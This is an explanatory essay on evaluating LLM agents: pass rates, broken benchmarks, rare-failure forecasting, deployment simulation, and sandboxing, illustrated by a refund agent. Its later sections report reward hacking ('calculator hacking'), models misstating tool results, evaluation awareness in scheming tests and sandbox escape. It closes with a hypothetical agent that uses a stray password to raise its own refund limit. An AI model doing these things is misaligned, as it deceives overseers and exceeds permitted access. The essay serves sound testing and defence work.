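| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
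|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of abilities. The templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. For a team with little time, this suggests that a good list of things to test matters more than a large number of examples. The groups were small, and the researchers were studying their own method. The participants also rated the severity of their own bugs, though a person who had written none of the tests gave almost the same ratings.

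### The same tests on language models

Racharak and colleagues adapted CheckList for language models that receive instructions and a few examples in plain English. They took 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions, altered each in several ways and gave both versions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With no examples in the instructions, GPT-4o's judgement of a message's sentiment followed the expected relation in 84 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the type of change, and Gemini's in 74 to 90 per cent. On the questions, both models' answers did so in 60 to 88 per cent of cases when they had no background information. Gemini answered yes when the researchers asked whether the United States Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but no when they swapped two letters in "sclerosis".

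Both models are now old, and some of these failures may be faults of the tests. The lowest rates on the questions were for negation, where the researchers' formula requires the opposite answer. But in their example "common" becomes "not uncommon", which means nearly the same, so a good model should not change its answer. GPT-4o's score on the same 50 original messages also varied between 45 and 47 from one batch of tests to the next, so some of the changed answers were probably random.

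Since 2025, testers have increasingly had to judge models' actions as well as their answers. Kohl and colleagues record every step an agent takes, such as a database lookup or a call to a tool, and compare these with the steps they expected. A developer can run these comparisons automatically after every change. Anthropic describes how Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, moved from grading by hand to using models as graders. Descript's product team writes the criteria, and people regularly check the grades. The company keeps one set of tests to measure quality and another to detect whether the agent has lost abilities it had before.

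Smaller teams often test more casually. Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, read 99 reports by software students who had built applications around language models. The most common approach was to try inputs by hand with some goals in mind, and the second was to try them with no plan. Fewer students used scripted or automated tests. The students were not professionals, but they had been taught testing and knew that it counted towards their grade.

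### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different token early in a reply can change everything after it. A developer can turn off the random draw by setting a value called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

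A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that engineers asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

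The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. If it adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from several users together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The shop's agent may therefore reply differently because other people are using the same server. When the engineers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual method.

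A shop that rents its model cannot change the server it runs on. Even if the outputs were repeatable, the shop would know only how the agent answers one exact wording, and the next customer will phrase the request differently.

### From a pass to a pass rate

Because of this variation, testers can't conclude much from one successful run of a case. They run each case several times and report a pass rate, the share of runs that succeed. They then set a threshold, such as 95 per cent, below which they won't release the system.

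The right threshold depends on how people will use the system. Anthropic's guide distinguishes between the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and the chance that all k succeed. For an agent with a pass rate of 75 per cent and three independent attempts, these are

at least one success: 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent
three successes: 0.75³ ≈ 42 per cent.

The first figure suits a programmer who can ask for three solutions and keep the one that works. The shop needs the second because each customer gets only one attempt. Even at a pass rate of 95 per cent, the chance that ten customers in a row are treated correctly is only about 60 per cent.

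A single pass threshold for all tests would hide the same differences as a single safety score. The shop might accept a clumsy tone in 5 per cent of replies but no false promise of money in any test. Anthropic recommends separating difficult tasks, where a low pass rate is normal and leaves room for improvement, from regression tests, where the rate should be close to 100 per cent. Once an agent reliably passes a difficult task, the task can move to the regression set. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to track overall pass rates over time, so that they don't stop work for every expected fluctuation.

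### Is 91 worse than 95?

Suppose the old version of the refund agent passed 95 of 100 cases and the new version passes 91 of the same 100, with one run per case. The new version may be worse, or the drop may be due to chance.

Assume for the moment that the versions are equally good. Cases that both pass or both fail can't help to tell them apart. Where only one version passes, it is equally likely to be either of them, as with the toss of a coin. The old version failed five cases and the new one nine. If these are 14 different cases, the question is how often 14 tosses split at least as unevenly as nine to five, in either direction. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of tosses, 3,473 have five heads or fewer and another 3,473 have nine or more, so the chance is

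2 × 3,473 / 16,384 ≈ 42 per cent.

At the other extreme, the new version fails the same five cases as the old one and four more. Only those four count, and all of them go against the new version. The chance that four tosses all land the same way is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5 per cent.

Researchers commonly want this figure to be below 5 per cent before they rule out chance. Here it is between 12.5 and 42 per cent, depending on how many failures the versions share, so the drop could be due to chance. The result also doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. With 1,000 cases and the same pass rates, the old version would fail 50 and the new one 90, and equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven no more than about once in a thousand tests.

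The shop can learn something without writing 900 more cases by running both versions ten times on each case that only one of them failed. If the old version passes a case every time and the new one never does, the new version has lost that ability, regardless of the total scores. Running all 100 cases ten times would also reduce random variation, but the result would still describe only those 100 cases.

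A strict threshold can also cause false alarms. Suppose the shop blocks any new version that scores more than two points below the old one, and each case has a 95 per cent chance of passing on every run. With 100 cases, this rule would block an unchanged agent about one time in five. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore real regressions.

### When the test is wrong

All of this arithmetic assumes that a failed test means a bad output. In 2026, OpenAI checked this assumption for two widely used sets of programming tasks. In both, a model receives a description of a problem in a real software project and has to change the code. The change counts as correct if it passes unit tests that the model can't see.

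SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 of them. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of the 138.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are more likely among tasks that a good model keeps failing, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole set. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that are too easy to pass.

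In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution with another name failed. The shop would make the same mistake if it required the exact words "I have refunded £35" and rejected "£35 is on its way back to your card". In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

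OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Engineers separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent. Neither group examined the tasks that the filter had let through, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

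According to the engineers, this audit also found that the tests for 9.4 per cent of the tasks checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of all tasks. If 30 per cent were broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones, and those passes are poor evidence of skill. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the set.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming these tests for failures because it sells models that they grade. However, it also reported faults that inflated scores, including those of its own models. Other test authors have found similar problems. Anthropic mentions a programming test that required a file to be in a particular place but did not tell the agent where to put it. Its guide recommends writing a sample solution for every task to prove the task is possible. The guide says that if a strong model fails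 all 100 attempts at a task, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model.

### Training to the test

A more basic objection to fixed tests is that a model may learn the test cases without learning the ability they are meant to measure. This can happen because developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, or by accident when public tests end up in the training data.

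OpenAI's first audit found strong signs of such accidental learning. The auditors had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of these, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for. It had apparently learned of this setting from the project's public release notes.

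The usual response is to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. OpenAI recommends that experts write new tasks privately, and that anyone who publishes tests protect them with a password or include a marker that lets developers filter them out of training data. SWE-bench Pro, which was designed partly to avoid the problem, gives this approach some support, because OpenAI found fewer and milder signs that models had seen its tasks.

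Secret tests become less reliable with reuse, even if no model ever trains on them. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its agent on the same 100 secret cases and releases the one with the highest score. If all 20 have a true pass rate of 90 per cent, the winner will score about 95 per cent, because the shop has picked the luckiest version. On 100 new cases it would probably score about 90 per cent. The shop should therefore keep a final set that it uses only once, after it has chosen a version.

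Fresh cases also have to break the patterns a model could have relied on in the old ones. Templates can produce thousands of new requests with other names and prices, but a model that has learned only the sentence pattern will pass them all. New images from the same source would not have revealed the classifier's trouble with hands. Recent customer messages, especially those that led to complaints, are a better source, but they won't help with failures too rare to appear in a few hundred cases or with models that behave differently when they detect a test.

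Replacing tests makes progress harder to measure. If this month's agent scores 91 on new cases and last month's scored 95 on old ones, the new cases may be harder, so the shop has to run the old agent on them too. Keeping tests private also prevents outsiders from checking them for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in the public ones.

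## What a passed test suite shows about failures in use

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 recent customer messages that played no part in developing the refund agent, runs the chosen version once on each, and every case passes. The manager concludes that the agent will rarely fail with real customers. Her conclusion depends on four premises:

- The test messages resemble the ones that customers will send.
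- The test oracle is right about which replies are correct.
- The agent behaves the same way in a test as it does with a customer.
- The version that passed is the version that the shop releases.

Even if all four are true, 1,000 passes leave room for more failures than she might expect.

### The most that a clean run can show

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on a randomly chosen message. It passes one message with probability 1 − p, and n independent messages in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Testers commonly rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left, called the 95 per cent upper limit, is the solution of

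(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

If the agent passes all 1,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent. An agent that fails three times in every thousand messages would still pass them all about one time in 20, and in a million uses it would fail about 3,000 times. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. To show that the agent fails less than once in a million uses, the shop would need about 3 million trials without a failure. At one minute per reply, staff would need 50,000 hours to grade them.

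These figures apply only if every case passes. If one of the 1,000 cases fails, the same method gives a limit of about 4.7/n, or 0.47 per cent.

### Cars and aircraft

Engineers who build cars and aircraft have known about this problem for decades. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the formula to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

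To estimate the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20 per cent, a company would need about 8.8 billion miles of test driving, which would take 100 cars about 400 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers. Test driving can therefore show how safe the cars are for common harms long before it can for the worst ones.

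Aircraft software has to meet stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. If the system only just met that standard, engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

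Testing a flight computer is difficult partly because it handles ten or more inputs a second, and any of them could cause a failure. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. The refund agent is closer to this second case. It may get a few hundred messages a day, the shop can run many tests at once, and the agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an autopilot. But Butler and Finelli add that a tester must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

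Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If she starts with no opinion about the software and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without a failure is therefore 50 per cent. The same reasoning applies to cases. After 1,000 refund cases without a failure, the manager should put the chance that the agent will get through the next 1,000 without one at 50 per cent, and the next 9,000 at 10 per cent.

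Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a shop's record of good releases justifies confidence in the next one. If every release has the same unknown chance of success, and all n so far have succeeded, the estimated chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good versions give 6/7, or about 86 per cent, so a good record helps but falls far short of certainty. The formula also assumes that the new version is similar to the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

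### What the formula takes for granted

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini from a mailing list about system safety. Strigini agrees with RAND's conclusion but says it holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same, and if the distance driven is the only evidence of safety.

The conditions can fail in several ways in the shop. If the 1,000 test messages came from one template and differ only in names and prices, they are closer to a single trial than to 1,000 independent ones. The messages may also come from the wrong period. An agent that handles January's returns well may do badly in a heatwave, when customers write about fans that arrived too late to be useful. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for converting a reliability figure from one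 setting into a figure for another.

The limit also depends on what share of failures the oracle detects. If the shop's model grader detects only half of all bad replies, 1,000 apparent passes give an upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the rate of bad replies, instead of 0.3 per cent.

Testing can itself change the version. If the agent fails one case and a programmer rewrites its instructions so that it passes, the agent is, strictly speaking, a new system with no test record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired version for a long time.

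Repairs also bring less and less benefit. In records from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and the rest may each appear very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

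### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail result discards some information, because a message that produced a good reply once may produce a bad one the next time it is sent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each test message produces a given bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Much of the risk at deployment comes from the few messages with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they looked for a pattern in how the highest values grow as the number of messages increases.

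An invented example shows the pattern. The shop measures how likely each of its 1,000 test messages is to make the agent promise a forbidden refund. The tenth-highest probability, which marks the top 1 per cent, is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The highest, which marks the top 0.1 per cent, is one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many messages, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third at each tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

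| Number of messages | Expected highest probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1 in 60 |

The shop would forecast that one of its next 100,000 customers will send a message that draws out a forbidden promise in about one of every 60 replies, even though no test has failed. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values instead of two and justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century.

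As a shortcut for measuring such small probabilities, they mostly multiplied the model's probabilities for each token in one fixed sentence, such as a short instruction for making a dangerous substance. For each of 19 substances, they generated 100,000 requests, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others.

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Many of these errors were probably harmless differences between tiny probabilities, because the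 average absolute error was below 0.02.

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times and looked for a key word anywhere in the answers. Their forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the highest probability of the key word appearing would exceed one half. This version of the method needs at least a million answers, although the researchers suggest ways to reduce the number.

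The method also depends heavily on the first premise. The researchers drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test set. A popular chat assistant may receive billions of requests, and no one has checked whether the line stays straight at that scale.

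### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can make its tests resemble real use by taking them from real conversations. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method and reports how well it predicted the behaviour of four models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers work at OpenAI and used its private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main study.

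The researchers pick a random point in a past conversation with the current model and keep only the text up to the user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply, and a third model grades it for each type of misbehaviour on a list. The share of replies with each misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the candidate is released, the same grader examines its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates. The shop could do something similar by running last month's customer messages through next month's agent with a dummy payment system.

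The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some for replays and others to check the forecasts. They came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe only part of the traffic.

Most of the forecasts were retrospective, but for GPT-5.4 the researchers registered theirs publicly. They first did so on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the results but did not all come before the release. This table shows five of the 20 types of misbehaviour, as rates per 100,000 replies:

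| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| States as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator and presents this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

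The first three forecasts were very good, but the last two predicted a fall when the rate rose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. According to the summary, the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger, and the worst for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21.

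### Was it better than a simple guess?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two methods that take less work. One is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports scores on these prompts when it releases a model, and the researchers converted the scores into expected rates. The scores cover only nine of the 20 types of misbehavior.

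The simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse, mainly because of the two bad forecasts in the table. It beat the Challenging Prompts for six of nine types, with a 4.7 per cent chance of doing at least that well by luck. The researchers say this result doesn't count as confirmation, because they found and corrected an error in the rival method after they saw the outcomes. The simulation had won eight of nine before the corrections, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting changes that made their own method look worse.

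The simulation did much better where behaviour changed a lot. For the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it beat the assumption of no change eight times. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes this large in disallowed content, such as hate speech, while the Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the researchers could identify these cases only after the release, so a developer who sees a forecast of a large rise can't yet know whether it is accurate or an artefact of the simulation.

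To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch came from a difference in the software that ran the model, which they have since fixed. Changes in what users asked for mattered less, but all of these models served the same product, and a release with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

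Replays are harder when the model uses tools, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses. A judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

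The study also gives reason to doubt that the released version is the same as the tested one. For a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between successive models. Users' requests change over time, and OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions during that period. The failure rate in use can therefore differ greatly from the rate measured in testing, even under the same model name.

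### Calculator hacking

The misbehaviour with the worst forecast, which the researchers named calculator hacking, is also the best evidence for the method. GPT-5.1 had learned to call its web browser to do simple arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. OpenAI had no test for it before the release because nobody had thought a model might do it.

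Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found calculator hacking. They conclude that the search would have caught the problem before release. The old conversations contained no examples because no earlier model had shown this behaviour, but the requests in them were enough to provoke it. The later forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that they could find the behaviour without being able to predict its frequency.

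This is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew what the search ought to find. When they examined about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they found no new type of misbehaviour. They calculate that this rules out any new type that occurs in more than about one in 35,000 replies, but they had to assume that the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

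The 3/n formula also applies here. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays, so the company still uses tests designed to find rare and severe failures.

### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were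 right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on the old conversations as in real use. But for six types of misbehaviour that mostly concern agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. An outsider would learn little from them about how a refund agent uses its payment tool.

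Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models, although the ranking hardly changed with an older OpenAI model as the judge. Only OpenAI could check the WildChat forecasts against reality, and only for its own models. Other companies would have to publish similar comparisons before outsiders could rely on public conversations to judge their models.

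### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Testers then can't safely assume that the agent acts the same way with customers as it does in tests, and running more tests doesn't solve the problem. If the refund agent follows the policy only when it recognises a test, even 3 million trials without a failure would show only how it behaves in tests.

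Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitoring model read GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for any reasoning about how its work was being overseen or graded. These are the results, as a percentage of records:

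| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the user or developer) | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-bench programming tasks | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |

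When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognise ordinary tests almost every time. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users seem mainly to have been trying out the model or looking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted, and the figures in the second column are much lower. Even the 26.8 per cent is not typical of tests for scheming, because it comes mostly from one large set of tasks in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety test. In eight of the 15 sets, the model never wrote that it recognised a test. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so the column could understate the problem.

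It is harder to establish whether the recognition changes behaviour. The monitor also scored, from 0 to 100, how much the reasoning about oversight affected the model's decisions. The average was 72.7 in the tests for reward hacking and 50.5 in the tests for scheming, compared with 0.08 in real conversations. These scores are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. A stronger experiment would give the model the same task with and without the clues and compare its behaviour.

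The figures for replayed conversations are encouragingly close to those for real use. They also suggest that the shop could improve its own tests by using real messages. With their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, these look less like a test than a tidy request from "Test Customer 7" does. But all of these measurements come from one model that was in use by December 2025, and a more capable model may detect subtler signs of a test.

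### Proof instead of testing

Every method so far examines a sample of behaviour and draws conclusions about the rest. In formal verification, an engineer instead proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. For the refund agent, she could try to prove that the harness never sends a payment of more than £100 without staff approval, whatever output it receives from any model. Such a proof would remove the need for millions of trials, and it would still hold if the model behaved differently in tests than in use or if the supplier replaced it overnight.

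Littlewood and Strigini describe two problems with relying on proofs. One is that people and proof software make mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce these. The more fundamental problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. In 1993, they knew of no practical problem for which a proof gave almost complete assurance.

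The £100 rule shows how a specification can fall short. An agent that pays one customer £100 ten times obeys it, and so does a harness that pays £35 twice for the same kettle. The engineer can add a rule that total refunds for an order must never exceed its price. To prove that the harness obeys this rule, she has to describe how the payment service behaves, including when it responds late. If she assumes that a request without a response has always failed, her proof will be valid, but the harness will still pay the customer £70 when the first response is late.

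The learned part is harder still, because the engineer would first need a formal definition of a correct reply, and nobody has one for a message like the one about the smelly kettle. She can prove limits on what the harness will do with the model's decision, but the shop still has to test whether the decision was good.

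## Sandboxes and the evidence they give

An engineer who can't prove how the refund agent will behave can still run the whole agent in a sandbox. The sandbox has to limit the agent's reach, so that the agent can't lose the shop much money, and record what the agent does, so that the shop can learn how it behaves.

### The layers of the boundary

Sandboxes apply least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. The refund agent needs to look up orders and request payments, but not to read staff emails or change prices. Engineers enforce the rule in several layers because each layer leaves something exposed.

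| Layer | What it restricts | What the program still shares with the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Access to other programs' memory | The operating system, and usually the user's files and network |
| Container | Which processes, files and connections the program can see | The host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system |
| Virtual machine | Access to the host's operating system, because the program gets its own | The hardware and the software that divides it up |
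| Files | Which folders the program can read or change | Any folder an engineer makes available |
| Network | Which addresses the program can contact | Every address on the permitted list |
| Credentials | Which passwords and keys the program can use | Whatever those keys open |
| Permitted actions | Which operations the program can carry out, such as refunds of up to £100 | The effects of those operations |
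| Logs | Nothing, but they record what the program did | The record itself, if the program can change it |

Containers differ from virtual machines mainly in that all containers on a computer share one kernel, so a flaw in it can expose the whole computer. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a guide for the university's own developers, describes a small virtual machine for coding agents. The agent can work on one project's files and contact a limited set of outside addresses, but it cannot reach the computer's other files, running programs or secrets. The virtual machine doesn't protect the project's own files from the agent, because they are inside the boundary.

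The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published free software for building sandboxes. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the software includes containers for ordinary tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. Researchers have shown that AI models can escape weakly configured containers, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark that measures this ability. Virtual machines provide stronger isolation, but Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, list unknown software flaws and wrong settings as risks that remain with both containers and virtual machines.

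Credentials need their own layer of protection because a stolen key can work from anywhere. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, the documentation of an open-source project, describes three ways an agent can misuse them. The agent may read a password file to save the user a step, obey a hostile message that asks for the file's contents, or inherit keys that the user's other programs left available. The safest protection against all three is to keep the keys outside the sandbox, as Cambridge's arrangement does by keeping a login token on the host computer.

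Layers of the same kind can differ greatly in strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scheme from March 2026 that grades each layer from 0 to 4. A grade of 0 means that nothing is enforced, and 1 means that the program can ignore the layer. A grade of 2 means that software blocks the program but an operator could change the setting, and 3 means that the kernel enforces the limit irreversibly. A grade of 4 means that the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The taxonomy includes grades for 26 products, based mostly on documentation rather than hands-on tests.

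### A sandbox for the refund agent

The shop's engineers copy 5,000 past orders into a virtual machine and replace the customers' names, addresses and card details with invented ones. They also build a fake payment service, like the one in the unit tests, which records every refund but moves no money. The sandbox contains no real passwords or keys, so the shop's bank account has a grade of 4 on the taxonomy's scale. The agent can contact only one outside address, the server of the company that supplies its model.

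The log and the stop control are outside the virtual machine, where the agent can't change them. In AISI's toolkit, the controlling program also runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's tool calls into it. AISI warns that an agent might one day try to attack the controlling program from inside the sandbox, and is working on defences.

The stop control ends a run automatically if the agent tries to contact a forbidden address. Coder's chief executive sees two gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer, such as an automatic stop control, for what happens after containment fails, and it grades the quality of logs but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. The engineers should therefore trigger the stop control on purpose and measure how long it takes to work. Singh and colleagues likewise want the record to show that each control was active during the run and what it did.

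Suppose the shop also plans to give the agent a web browser for tracking parcels. During a trial, a customer asks for a £140 refund on a broken coffee machine. The harness rejects the payment because it is over the limit. The agent then finds a stray password in an order note, uses it to raise the limit to £200 on the shop's settings page, and pays the refund. No money moves, because the password is a dummy and the settings page is a copy. The log records every step, so the engineers can remove passwords from the real notes and block the agent from the settings page before release. They would have missed the problem if they had cleaned up the notes when they copied the orders.

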